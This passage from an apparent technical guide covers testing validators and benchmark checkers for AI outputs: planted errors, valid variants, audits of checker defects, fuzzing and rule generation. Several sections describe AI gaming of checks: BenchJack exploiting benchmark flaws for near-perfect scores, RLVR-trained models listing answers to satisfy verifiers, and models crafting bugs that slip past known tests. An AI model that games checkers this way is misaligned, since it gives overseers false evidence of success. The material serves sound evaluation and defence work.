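The first three kinds of planted error closely match the three things the checkers test, which favours a high score. In a separate audit of 128 verdicts on real agent outputs, the checker agreed with a doctoral student's judgement on 122 and made three false alarms and three misses. In one miss, the agent put the slides in the right order but also changed the size of every slide, and no rule covered slide size. In one false alarm, the agent correctly removed a blank page but failed a rule that required the page break to be stored in a particular way.

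The audit doesn't give a coverage figure, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the 128 outputs were wrong. With three misses, coverage would be 95% if 60 outputs were wrong and 85% if 20 were.

### What official benchmark checkers accept

The *Veritas* tests also found gaps in the hand-written checks of DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues call these the strongest official checkers they examined. A correct solution is a patch, a set of edits to existing code. The team removed one block of edits at a time from the correct patch and ran the official checks on what remained. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks.

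A task counts among the 36 if its checks accept even one incomplete patch, so a task whose patch has many blocks has more chances to fail. The result therefore doesn't mean that the checks catch two thirds of errors. When the team also tried removing single lines, the checks for 50 tasks gave full marks to an incomplete patch. On at least 18 of those tasks, the missing line was only a comment or documentation, so the team reports the figure for whole blocks.

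Another benchmark, τ²-bench, is closer to the refund assistant. An agent talks to a simulated airline or bank customer, and the official checker mainly compares the final database with the correct one. The team planted errors by removing one step from the correct sequence of actions or changing one value to a neighbouring one.

| Result | Tasks out of 146 |
|---|---|
| Caught every planted error | 89 |
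| Rejected a run that did nothing, but accepted at least one planted error | 33 |
| Could not tell a run that did nothing from a correct one by comparing databases | 24 |

In the middle group, the checker caught an average of 53% of each task's planted errors. In the last group, the right response leaves the database unchanged, so a run that does nothing also passes the database check. 23 of those 24 tasks had no other check, so an empty run got full marks.

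*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional tasks, used a model to read the code of 82 checkers and look for errors they would accept. Running the suggested counterexamples confirmed defects in 27 checkers, including some that rejected correct work. One checker for a data-processing task compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to an output that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

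*Veritas* is mainly a system for generating checkers with a model, and its checkers rejected too many correct results. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 89% of the damaged results that the official tests also reject, but accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. A mutation score alone would have made them look good, because it doesn't count false alarms.

### Making the planted errors harder

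A checker can get a high score because the planted errors are too easy. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, found this with 3,000 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce the behaviour of scientific software. The agent sees some inputs and outputs and writes a program. A checker then runs the program on hidden inputs and compares its outputs with those of the real software. The checker caught conspicuous errors in a first round of tests, so the team built a harder set:

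- a number just outside the permitted tolerance
- one changed value deep inside an otherwise correct output
- a consistent shift in all the numbers
- the correct output for a different input
- the output of a program that ignores one of its inputs

After adjustments, the checker rejected all 28,808 wrong outputs and accepted all 7,065 valid ones. But the team had used these tests to choose some of the tolerances and strengthen the comparison of 3D shapes, so the perfect score partly reflects tuning. The tolerance tests also confirm only that the code enforces its stated tolerance, so a tolerance that is too wide would still pass.

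The team therefore froze the checker and tested it on 1,200 new cases from 100 tasks, with errors such as wrong units and outputs spliced together from two inputs. The checker accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs and rejected 6 of 400 valid ones. Two of the three misses were circuit simulations that differed from the correct result by one unit, which was within the tolerance.

The checker's apparent miss rate of 0.4% is low enough that mistakes in the expected verdicts matter. Two people judged 200 of the cases without seeing those verdicts and, after settling their disagreements, overturned four of them (2%). By their final judgement, the checker had accepted 2 of 100 wrong outputs, a miss rate of 2% with a Wilson interval of about 0.6% to 7%.

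Zhang and colleagues ran a similar tolerance test on a model judge from another benchmark, *MCP-Atlas*. The judge's instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 of 500 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

An easy way to plant plausible errors is to give an input the correct output for a different input. If the refund shop swapped two customers' outputs, every field would look normal and its original validator would accept them. The scientific checker catches such swaps because it has the right answer for each input.

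### How late the checks catch an error

When an agent works through many steps, a wrong value may pass several checks before one fails. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on long office workflows built from shorter tasks. A model had written a check for each step and for the final state. The team changed one intermediate value at a time, for example by moving a date by a week, leaving out a fee or swapping a name. They then reran the workflow and recorded which check failed first.

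| First sign of the planted error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A check on a later step | 4,711 | 26% |
| The check on the final state | 823 | 5% |
| Only a comparison with the correct final outputs and stored data | 6,394 | 36% |
| None | 5,929 | 33% |
| Total | 17,857 | 100% |

A live system can't make the comparison in the third row because it doesn't have the correct result. The checks alone caught 5,534 changes, or 31%. But in the fourth row, the final outputs and stored data matched those of the correct run, so many of those changes may have been harmless. Excluding that row, the checks caught 46%.

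Most of the final checks were originally too weak to be useful. Of 135 checks on the shorter tasks, 76 referred only to values computed during the same run. If an agent reads the wrong price and uses it consistently, a check that compares the total with that price still passes. Hu and colleagues fixed this by replacing the intermediate values in the checks with known correct ones. With this change and the comparison in the third row, 327 of 417 candidate workflows caught at least half of their planted errors, whereas only 3 would have done so without either.

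### Production validators

All these results come from benchmark checkers, most of which have access to the correct answer or final state, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a production validator would do. The test is easier to apply to production, since it requires only some confirmed correct outputs and the data that the validator reads. A team can run it on a copy of its production validator, disconnected from the payment program so that a missed error has no effect. Planting errors in the running system requires more safeguards.

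### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The assumption that a wrong answer is close to a correct one sometimes holds for language models. In Ray's calendar test, the duration was the only error in 102 of 104 failed outputs. A tester could have imitated these failures well by changing only the duration, but would still have had to choose that field.

The coupling effect is less dependable. If the shop plants the lamp mix-up by changing only the order number, the rule that the amount must equal the price paid catches it. But a model that confuses the two orders might also copy the fan's price, and this more complex error would pass because the amount would match the order number. Planting only the simple version would overstate the validator's coverage.

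Research on software bugs gives some idea of how closely planted errors can resemble real ones. Wang and colleagues' system, SMART, shows a model similar bugs from a collection of 130,000 and asks it to plant new ones. They evaluated it using 1,991 real bugs in Java programs. In 92.6% of cases, the tests that revealed a real bug could also detect bugs that SMART had planted, compared with 57.9% and 32.0% for two earlier model-based methods.

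Wang and colleagues also compare which tests fail:

similarity = number of tests that fail on both bugs / √(tests that fail on the real bug × tests that fail on the planted bug)

If a real bug makes four tests fail, a planted one makes nine fail, and three tests fail for both, the similarity is 3/√(4 × 9), or 50%. The average for SMART was 38%, compared with 26% for the better of the two earlier methods. Even when the same tests can detect both bugs, the planted one usually behaves quite differently.

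This measure can't be used for real errors that the validator misses, because they fail none of its rules and the formula would divide by zero. The research therefore compares planted errors with bugs that tests can find, but a team with a validator most needs to imitate the errors that its rules miss.

The score also changes greatly with how the errors are planted. Kiele and colleagues tested this on 164 Python functions, each with a few original tests and many extra ones that could confirm a bug. They compared a rule-based tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they ran both with and without access to the original tests. The table leaves out changes that didn't run and those that no test caught.

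| Who planted the bugs | Caught by the original tests | Caught only by the extra tests | Mutation score of the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 1,473 | 126 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests hidden | 143 | 20 | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests shown | 4 | 144 | 3% |

The original tests were the same in every row. When the model was shown them, it targeted behavior they didn't check. Its bugs weren't especially obscure, since code with a typical bug still failed between 10% and 30% of the extra tests.

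The first two rows may not be the most relevant ones even for a model that makes an honest mistake, because a model that retries after a rejection has often seen the validator's error message. In another experiment, Kiele and colleagues kept the tests hidden but told the model which one had caught its bug, and allowed up to three attempts. The share of functions in which it planted a confirmed bug that passed the original tests rose from 12% to 84%. The model was looking for such bugs, so the figure doesn't apply directly to ordinary retries, but those can still remove the errors that the rules catch and leave the ones they miss.

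Hu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between planted and real errors in computer-use agents. In 619 real failures by six agents, bad planning and misreading the screen accounted for 57% of root causes. In an earlier dataset with planted errors, 71% of root causes were mistakes in carrying out actions, such as invalid clicks. Those mistakes usually show at once, whereas 78% of the real errors took at least three steps to show. The team therefore tested the agents on real failures and kept planted errors for testing the checks.

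A team can make its planted errors more realistic by copying real ones. If the refund shop has found 12 misses in a random sample, it can work out what went wrong in each and make the same mistake in other correct outputs. For example, if the model took both the number and the price from the wrong order, the shop would change both fields together. Running a new check on the altered outputs would show whether it catches the mistake in general or only in the original example. The shop could also use the sample to set rough weights for the kinds of error it contains, though 12 misses are too few to reveal every kind.

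## Testing a validator with valid variants, ordinary errors and attacks

The mutation score from planted errors doesn't measure false alarms, so a test suite also needs correct outputs, including some that look different from what the author of the rules expected. A team can rerun the suite whenever it changes a rule, a prompt or the model.

Yin and colleagues sort the cases in VerifierBench into four groups. The table applies these groups to the refund assistant and the customer whose $64 lamp arrived with a broken shade.

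| Group | Cases in VerifierBench | Refund example | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference output | 222 | The lamp's order, $64, "Lamp arrived damaged" | Accept |
| Valid variant | 1,344 | The same refund with the reason "Shade arrived cracked" | Accept |
| Ordinary error | 2,629 | The same refund with the fan's order number | Reject |
| Attack | 798 | A reason invented to satisfy the keyword rule when the customer reported no fault | Reject |

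The shop's original validator gets only the first of these right. It rejects the valid variant because the reason contains none of the required keywords, and it accepts the other two. Each case has to include both the output and the data that the validator reads, such as the order records and the customer's message.

Of the valid variants in VerifierBench, 840 change only the presentation and 504 complete the task differently. The ordinary errors include unfinished work, missing steps, slightly wrong values, and changes that break something else. The attacks exploit gaps in the checks, fake a sign of success, or interfere with the checker.

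### Finding valid variants

Valid variants are harder to write than errors because the test writer has to know which details the task leaves open. Logs of ordinary runs can supply some of them. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends replaying an agent's runs through the rules before relying on those rules, to find legitimate actions that they reject. In the paper's experiments, this check found such rejections on five tasks and traced them to three rules. Training used the same rules unchanged, and 26 of the 71 successful runs they marked as violations were false alarms of this kind.

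In *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, researchers review every run in which the checker reported a failure although the agent had reached the goal. If a check was too specific, the only change they may make is to broaden it, and they keep the original verdicts for comparison. A broader check can let new errors through, so a team that uses this method should rerun the error and attack cases after each change.

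Someone who reads the validator's code before writing test cases may adopt its assumptions. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for simulated robots, tries to avoid this by having a model describe separately what the instruction requires and what the checker tests. The model then suggests situations that might satisfy one but not the other, and the audit stages them in the simulator. In one, the checker reported success while the robot was still holding a mouse in the air.

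### Six checks on the suite

Mistakes in the test cases would make the results misleading. VerifierBench takes its tasks and their existing checkers from other benchmarks. Yin and colleagues label each case from the task's requirements before running any checker, then apply six checks:

1. **Replay.** Run the existing checker on every case and compare its verdict with the label. Either could be wrong, so the researchers settle disagreements by going back to the requirements.
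2. **Repeatability.** Run the checker again on the same case from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
3. **Provenance.** Link every recorded verdict to the exact case and the version of the checker that produced it.
4. **Input-label consistency.** Look for cases in the same task that give the checker identical information but have opposite labels.
5. **Trivial baselines.** Confirm that the suite exposes a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution.
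6. **Mutation testing.** Change one check inside the checker and confirm that at least one case gets a different verdict.

A validator with fixed rules should give the same verdict on the same output every time, but it may not if it reads live data or runs a program. Zhang and colleagues excluded two of 140 programming tasks because the tests gave different verdicts on repeat runs. The model judge in *MCP-Atlas* was much less stable and changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks when given the same input twice.

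The consistency check can show that a validator lacks the evidence it needs. If the refund validator received only the model's output, a refund for the fan would look the same whether the fan or the lamp was broken.

Trivial baselines show how misleading an overall accuracy figure can be. The table applies the three trivial checkers to all 4,993 cases in VerifierBench:

| Checker | Correct cases accepted | Wrong cases rejected | All verdicts that are right |
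|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 31% |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 69% |
| Accepts only the reference solution | 14% | 100% | 73% |

The last checker would look perfect if the test had no valid variants, so Yin and colleagues score a checker by adding its two rates, in percent, and subtracting 100. The first two checkers in the table score 0, and a perfect one scores 100. For the main results, they average each rate across tasks, so a task with many cases doesn't count for more.

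### Removing a rule to test the suite

For the sixth check, Yin and colleagues made 1,410 altered checkers by removing a required check, making a condition always pass, or changing how the checker handled test results. The suites detected every change. A change counts as detected only if the original and altered checkers both return a verdict and the verdicts differ, so a crash doesn't count.

The refund shop could do the same with its $500 limit. Suppose the only case above the limit is a $640 refund with no order number. If the shop removes the limit, the schema check still rejects this case, so every verdict stays the same. The suite needs a $640 refund with nothing else wrong. If one rule always hides the effect of another, the shop can switch off the first rule in both versions and compare them. Yin and colleagues document 87 paired tests of this kind but report them separately.

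Removing a rule makes a validator more lenient, so only wrong outputs can reveal the change. Making a rule stricter tests whether the suite's correct outputs can reveal the change. The $64 lamp refund would do so if the shop lowered the limit to $50, but for a limit of $100 the suite would need a correct refund between $100 and $500.

These tests can't reveal a missing rule. The shop's original validator has no rule that connects the complaint to the item, so the tests have no such rule to remove. The suite could detect all the changes and still contain no case in which the model confuses two orders.

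An average over the whole suite can also hide a broken rule. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven defects in a customer-service agent. One removed the tool for cancelling airline reservations. The original agent had passed three of the tasks that required this tool, and the altered agent failed all three. But total passes rose from 25 to 27 out of 50 because results on other tasks happened to improve. On the seven tasks involving cancellation, the pass rate fell by 43 percentage points. When Yadav reran those tasks, the altered agent passed none of 21 attempts, but the original agent passed only three, so the first result had exaggerated the drop.

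A validator with fixed rules has less random variation, but its overall score can still hide a broken rule. If only four of 200 cases depend on a rule, a fault in that rule can lower the overall score by at most two percentage points. Reporting results for each requirement and each group of cases makes the fault visible.

### Faults in existing checkers

VerifierBench started with 267 tasks, each with an existing checker from another benchmark. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of them because of confirmed defects:

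| Defect | Tasks excluded |
|---|---|
| A parser counted skipped tests as passes | 35 |
| The answer key contradicted the rules for optional arguments | 5 |
| The checker misread test output and gave full marks to an empty report | 3 |
| The checker treated a browser that failed to start as a successful check | 1 |
| Identical runs got different verdicts | 1 |

One parser caused 35 of the exclusions, so the 45 tasks don't represent 45 independent mistakes. All 35 came from Terminal-Bench, whose 37 tasks were all excluded.

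In 39 of the 45 tasks, the checker counted missing evidence as success. A refund validator could make the same mistake if the database doesn't respond and the code treats the empty result as "no earlier refunds". The rule against double refunds would then pass. The suite should therefore include cases in which a data source is unavailable. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system that answers business emails. The system's authorization step blocked the action in every simulated outage. It did not store those blocks, so a retry after the outage could get a new verdict.

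A checker can also pass an output based on evidence that doesn't show the task was done. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a tool in a clinical benchmark that reports a change to the records without making it. The benchmark's grader counts the tool's report as proof. For the refund shop, a test case could pair a success message with an unchanged payment record.

Other audits have found existing checkers that were too lenient and others that were too strict. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the code of 82 checkers for faults while a second model tried to refute each finding. Of the 158 findings that survived, 91 were about leniency and 29 about strictness. Running counterexamples on 70 of the findings confirmed 36 and refuted two. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks.

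Zhang and colleagues also cite a review of 1,699 programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which 93 developers flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. After the review, 68% of the tasks were discarded. A year later, an audit found that 26 of the 500 tasks selected from the remainder still had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

The 222 tasks left in VerifierBench passed all six checks. Yin and colleagues note that this doesn't prove every label is right, because a label and a checker can both be wrong in the same way.

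### Checkers that models write

In the main experiment, 19 models had to write new checkers for these 222 tasks. Each model saw the instruction and the environment, but not the existing checker or the test cases. It could write its own test solutions and run them before submitting the checker.

The checkers accepted 21% to 70% of correct cases, depending on the model, and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones. A crash or a missing verdict counts as a failure in both figures, but the checkers explicitly rejected most of the correct cases they failed to accept. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 62 out of 100, and its checkers accepted 67% of correct cases and rejected 95% of wrong ones.

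The gap depended on the type of task. These are averages over the 19 models:

| What the checker examines | Correct cases accepted | Wrong cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 79% | 86% |
| An agent's actions and the resulting data | 28% | 85% |
| Changes to program code | 40% | 91% |

Checkers that rejected every case for their task produced most of the false alarms, between 88% and 96% among nine models with detailed records. These checkers also inflated the models' apparent coverage.

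In a separate run of GPT-6 Astra, 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything. The full set accepted 64% of correct cases and rejected 95% of wrong ones. Without those 75, the acceptance rate would be about 97% and the rejection rate about 92%. Running one correct solution through each checker would have caught all 75, a third of the set.

Results on attack cases alone were almost useless for comparing models. On program code, the checkers from 17 of the 19 models accepted essentially none of the attacks. These included both Kimi K3, whose checkers accepted 80% of correct solutions, and GPT-5.1, whose checkers accepted none.

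### Why the models' own tests missed the faults

Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty checkers written by GPT-6 Astra. They chose these checkers to explain the false alarms, not to estimate how common each cause is. All 16 imposed a condition that the task didn't require. In eight cases, the model had tested the checker on its own correct solutions, and it accepted them. Those solutions met the unnecessary condition because the model had made the same assumption when writing both the checker and the tests.

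One task was to fix a bug in the web framework Django. The checker rejected any solution that edited a file with a certain name, apparently to protect the test system, although ordinary source files can also have that name. The model's own test solution edited a different file and passed. All four correct cases in VerifierBench edited a file with the forbidden name, so the checker rejected them.

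Another GPT-6 Astra checker for the same task protected the test files without forbidding that name. It accepted all four correct cases, and both checkers rejected all ten wrong ones. The second checker's own tests were no more varied than the first's, so they don't explain why it did better. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed the first checker's flaw. Nor would tests with wrong solutions, because a checker can reject a wrong solution for an unnecessary reason as well as a valid one.

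For the other eight checkers, no correct solution passed during the model's testing. One had to identify three office items in an order by keyword, but its keyword list didn't include headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct cases. For all eight, the model wrote in its final message that it hadn't finished testing on correct solutions.

Part of the problem was the limit of 20 program runs per task, which covered both exploration and testing. In one set-up at high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used all 20 runs on 77 of 127 tasks. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks, it used them all before writing the first version of the checker.

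Tests written by a model can also miss errors. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task was to write a program that finds damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. A model-written checker ran each program on signals from an undamaged plate, which gave it no correct location to compare with the program's answer. It tested only whether the program returned a point on the plate, so a placeholder program that always returned the centre passed. A better checker altered the signals to imitate damage at a known point, then tested whether the program found that point.

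For each condition in a checker, Yin and colleagues suggest identifying the requirement behind it, then testing one case that changes a detail the task leaves open and another that violates the requirement. They did not test how well this method works. In the refund shop, the keyword rule would fail at the first step, because no requirement says that a reason must contain "damaged".

### Generating unusual inputs

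People tend to write test cases that they can imagine, so automatic generation is a useful addition. A property-based test states something that should hold for all valid inputs, and software generates many inputs to look for a counterexample. The refund shop might test these properties:

- Changing the order of the fields never changes the verdict.
- The validator never accepts more than the price paid minus earlier refunds.
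- If an amount is too large for an order, every larger amount is too large as well.

None of these properties requires a person to label the generated outputs, but a property can be trivial or wrong. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models often wrote properties that only checked the type of a result or that did not hold for the program.

Fuzzing runs a program on many random or unexpected inputs. *Large Language Models Based JSON Parser Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2024) distinguishes between altering valid inputs slightly and constructing new ones from a description of the format. A JSON schema can serve as that description. In *Deriving Semantics-Aware Fuzzers from Web API Schemas*, Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo (2021) built a tool that generates tests for web services from the services' published schemas. They compared eight fuzzers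 on 16 services, and for each service their tool found 1.4 to 4.5 times as many distinct defects as the next best fuzzer.

Fuzzing is good at finding odd values that a rule's author overlooked. Grynets and colleagues found two fields in their email system that were supposed to contain text but accepted a string of spaces. Random values are much less likely to produce a plausible business error. The shop's order numbers have eight digits, so a random one has a 1 in 100 million chance of matching the customer's order for the fan. A useful generator would pick from the customer's real orders.

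Differential testing is another way to get a verdict without labels. It runs two programs that should behave alike on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes it as a common way to find semantic errors, which don't make a program crash. The developers of Cedar, a language for access rules, use it to compare their production code with a formal model of how the code should behave. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that they also found four bugs while building that model and proving that Cedar's own validator was sound.

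The software that enforces a schema can be faulty too. More than 20 JSON Schema validators publish results on the official tests for the 2020-12 version of the standard, but only twelve, including the one presented in *Blaze* (2025), have a perfect score. Some validators that passed the official tests still made errors in the paper's own evaluation. A team could run two schema libraries on its stored outputs and investigate any disagreement, though this would miss errors that both libraries make.

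When a rule depends on only a few values, a team can test every combination. Grynets and colleagues did this for a rule that the email system may act without human approval only if the recipient is inside the company. They tried all action types, departments and escalation settings, including unknown values, and put hostile text in the email draft. The text had no effect because the authorization code never reads it. The first version of their property counted a legitimate support-ticket action as a violation, so they had to correct it before the code could pass.

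### Adversarial probing as a measurement

In adversarial probing, a person or a model searches for wrong outputs that the validator accepts. The result depends heavily on how the search is set up. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. A tester must therefore specify what counts as a success, which goals the attacker pursues, and what resources and information the attacker has.

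Two invented tests of the same refund validator show why:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | An employee | A model |
| Knowledge | The refund form only | The validator's full code |
| Budget | 5 attempts per goal | 500 attempts per goal |
| Success | A wrong refund reaches the bank | The validator accepts a wrong output |
| Goals achieved | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The second attacker had more information, more attempts and a lower standard for success, but the validator was no worse than in the first test. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

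The tester also needs a way to judge whether an attack succeeded that doesn't rely on the validator. Counting every accepted output as a successful attack may include outputs that are harmless and correct. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the real criterion for success from the judge that stands in for it, which can be a person, a model or a simple text match. An imperfect judge can make one system look safer than another when it isn't.

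*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker called BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, find weaknesses and build an exploit. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official process and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test. It succeeds if it gets a high score without doing the tasks.

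BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known agent benchmarks and reached nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The flaws included weak text matching, checkers that relied on information the agent could change, and poor separation between the agent and the checker. A production validator can have the same weaknesses, for example if an agent can write to a record that the validator reads. The result shows that an attacker with access to the code could cheat on these benchmarks, but not how often ordinary models do.

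Wang and colleagues then alternated between attacking and repairing four of the benchmarks that had no fundamental design flaws. The share of tasks open to exploitation fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and for two benchmarks it reached zero within three rounds. These figures apply to BenchJack's attacks, and a different attacker might find other exploits. A team that repairs its validator this way also needs to rerun the valid variants after each round to catch new false alarms.

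The team can add each successful attack to the test suite permanently once they have fixed the fault it exploited. The attack can then show whether the fault has come back, but it no longer measures resistance to new attacks, because the team wrote a rule specifically to stop it.

### Models that learn to satisfy a checker

A model can also find gaps in a checker without anyone asking it to. Many recent models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed checker scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training can therefore reward wrong answers that the checker accepts.

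*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets up a simple task in which a model can earn the reward with a wrong answer. The model replaces six digits with pairs of digits according to a table. A correct answer needs all six pairs, but the checker looks only at the last one. The checker never rejects a correct answer, so testing it with valid variants would not reveal the flaw. A model that guessed at random among the four possible pairs would get the reward 25% of the time and the right answer about once in 4,000 attempts.

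*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in existing models. The models had to work out a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from examples. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5 and Olmo 3, sometimes listed the answer for each train instead. The checker accepted the list because it gave the right direction for every example. This was more common on harder tasks and when models did more computation before answering. The researchers did not see it in models without such training, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Testing the answers on new trains would reveal the problem, because the list covers only the original ones.

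The refund shop could create the same pressure without training its model, by choosing whichever prompt gets the most outputs accepted. A prompt that tells the model to use the word "damaged" would raise the acceptance rate without making any refund more accurate. To compare prompts fairly, the shop needs correct answers that don't depend on the validator.

### Attack cases and ordinary traffic

Grynets and colleagues tested a hand-written validator that checks email drafts for personal data and forbidden promises. They report a precision of 0.733, a recall of 0.688 and a false-block rate of 0.308 on 29 labelled drafts. Recall here means coverage, and precision is the share of rejected drafts that really broke a rule. The three rates imply these counts:

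| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable draft | 9 | 4 |
| Draft that breaks a rule | 5 | 11 |

All five misses were violations in an unusual form, such as a paraphrase of a forbidden promise. All four false alarms were harmless numbers that looked like sensitive ones, such as a 16-digit order reference that the validator flagged as a card number. The developers can see from these patterns what to fix.

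We can infer much less about normal emails from these rates. The set had at least ten clear violations and eight clean drafts, and the researchers wrote the rest to get around the validator's list of patterns. They warn that the figures describe how the validator fails, not how often it would fail on real traffic.

Coverage depends on the share of violations that are hard to detect. Suppose that exactly ten of the 16 violations were clear and the validator caught them all. That would mean it caught only one of the six harder ones. If 5% of violations in real emails were that hard, coverage would be about 96%. If half were, it would be about 58%.

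Violations make up more than half of the test set, so precision would be lower where they are rarer, even if the other two rates stayed the same. In 10,000 emails with 100 violations, the validator would catch about 69 violations and wrongly block about 3,050 acceptable drafts, so precision would fall from 73% to about 2%.

To solve this problem, the developers would need to label a random sample of real emails, including ones that the validator accepted, which Grynets and colleagues had not yet done. Neither a confidence interval nor more attack cases would solve it. A confidence interval measures the effect of chance in a random sample, and these drafts are not a random sample.

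## Whether failures move into the specification

Once a team has a list of its validator's misses and false alarms, it has to work out what to fix. These errors also raise the possibility that fixed rules may not reduce failures at all, and may just replace the model's mistakes with mistakes by whoever wrote the rules. Yu and colleagues make a similar complaint about hand-written rules for agents: "the bottleneck simply moves from the model to the policy engineer." Testing this objection requires sorting failures by cause and comparing the same system with and without its validator.

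### Sorting a miss by its cause

Someone who has found a miss can trace it in this order:

1. Compare the output with the written rules. If it breaks one of them and still passed, the code is wrong.
2. If it obeys every written rule but breaks a requirement, list the data that the system held when the check ran. If a fixed rule could have used that data to tell this output from a correct one, the specification is wrong.
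3. If the data could not have settled the question, no rule could have caught the error.

| Miss in the refund shop | Written rule | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| A second full refund for the same lamp, because the code searches only the current month's refunds | One full refund per item | Code |
| A refund for the working fan, although the customer wrote that the lamp broke | None compares the complaint with the item | Specification |
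| A refund for a lamp that was never damaged | None, since the shop has only the customer's word | Evidence |

To confirm that a lack of evidence was the problem, the shop can look for a correct output that would come with exactly the same data. An honest customer and a dishonest one can send the same message about the same lamp, so a fixed rule has to give the same result for both. If the shop starts asking for photos, a rule could catch some of the false claims.

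Some misses described earlier are faults in the code. For example, the filter in Wang's pipeline let unmatched quotes through, and some JSON decoders ignore certain schema rules.

False alarms can be classified in much the same way. If a rejection follows the written rule, the rule is too strict or the validator needs more data. If it doesn't, the code is wrong. The rule has to be recorded outside the code, because reviewers can't distinguish a programming mistake from a deliberate policy by reading the code alone.

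### Failures left behind and failures created

In the earlier estimate for the refund shop, the model got 588 of 10,000 refunds wrong. The validator caught 300 of these, missed 288 and rejected 100 correct refunds. If employees handle the 300 properly but nobody releases the 100 correct ones, the number of failures falls from 588 to 388.

The validator created 100 of the 388 remaining failures, all of them false alarms. It missed the other 288, which would have happened without a validator too, so those failures have not moved into the rules.

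Validators can cause failures by blocking legitimate work, as when model-written checkers rejected valid solutions, or by creating deadlocks in which no action can satisfy the rules. They can also lead to new mistakes, for example when an agent tries something worse after a rejection. Sometimes an error only changes form. In *The Constraint Tax*, enforcing a schema turned small models' invalid outputs into ones that fit the schema but had wrong answers.

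A list of the errors a validator currently misses doesn't show which ones also occur without it and which are new. To tell them apart, the team has to run the same tasks with and without the validator and count both the errors that disappear and the new ones.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, allows this comparison for rules that a model wrote. The model wrote them from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. Each rule specifies a condition, the tools it restricts and the policy sentence it came from. Rules block a tool either while the condition holds or until it holds.

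People first prepare a list of conditions that code can test, such as whether a ticket is basic economy. A model with 26 billion parameters then goes through the policy five times and proposes rules that use those conditions. Code checks each proposal against the list of tools and their inputs, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps the rules that appear in most of the five runs. This reduced 79 candidates to 10 rules for the airline and 53 to 5 for the retailer.

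The checks found these structural defects:

| Defect | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's approval for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads a value that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and code cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
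| Total | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The first defect came from a sensible clause in the retail policy, which requires the agent to identify the customer at the start, by email address or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no customer could have logged in and every tool would have stayed blocked.

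The percentages count candidates, so a mistake the model repeats across its five runs can be counted more than once. The number of faulty rules that would have gone live is a better measure of the danger. In a separate run without any of the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A larger model also had this problem. Of 91 candidate rules from a frontier model, six read a value that the tool does not take. Another rule required airline customers to log in, although the airline system has no login tool. That rule applied to all 14 tools, so it would have blocked every call.

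These defects are specification errors that code can find without understanding the policy. But each check covers only one rule, so two rules that each pass can still block each other. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file with this conflict, and it loads without a warning.

### Rules that are sound in form and wrong in meaning

Under a telecom policy used during development, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that passed every structural check but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them.

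The team caught the problem by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent that had run without them. In the successful conversations, about half of which included a payment request, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 such requests. The same condition also guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have blocked none of 44 calls. The team therefore removed the condition from the payment request tool and kept it on the line restoration tool.

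Replay needs no new labels, but it needs a threshold, because a successful conversation can still contain a call that the policy forbids. Yu and colleagues flag a rule only if it blocks at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so a rule that wrongly blocks a smaller share goes unnoticed.

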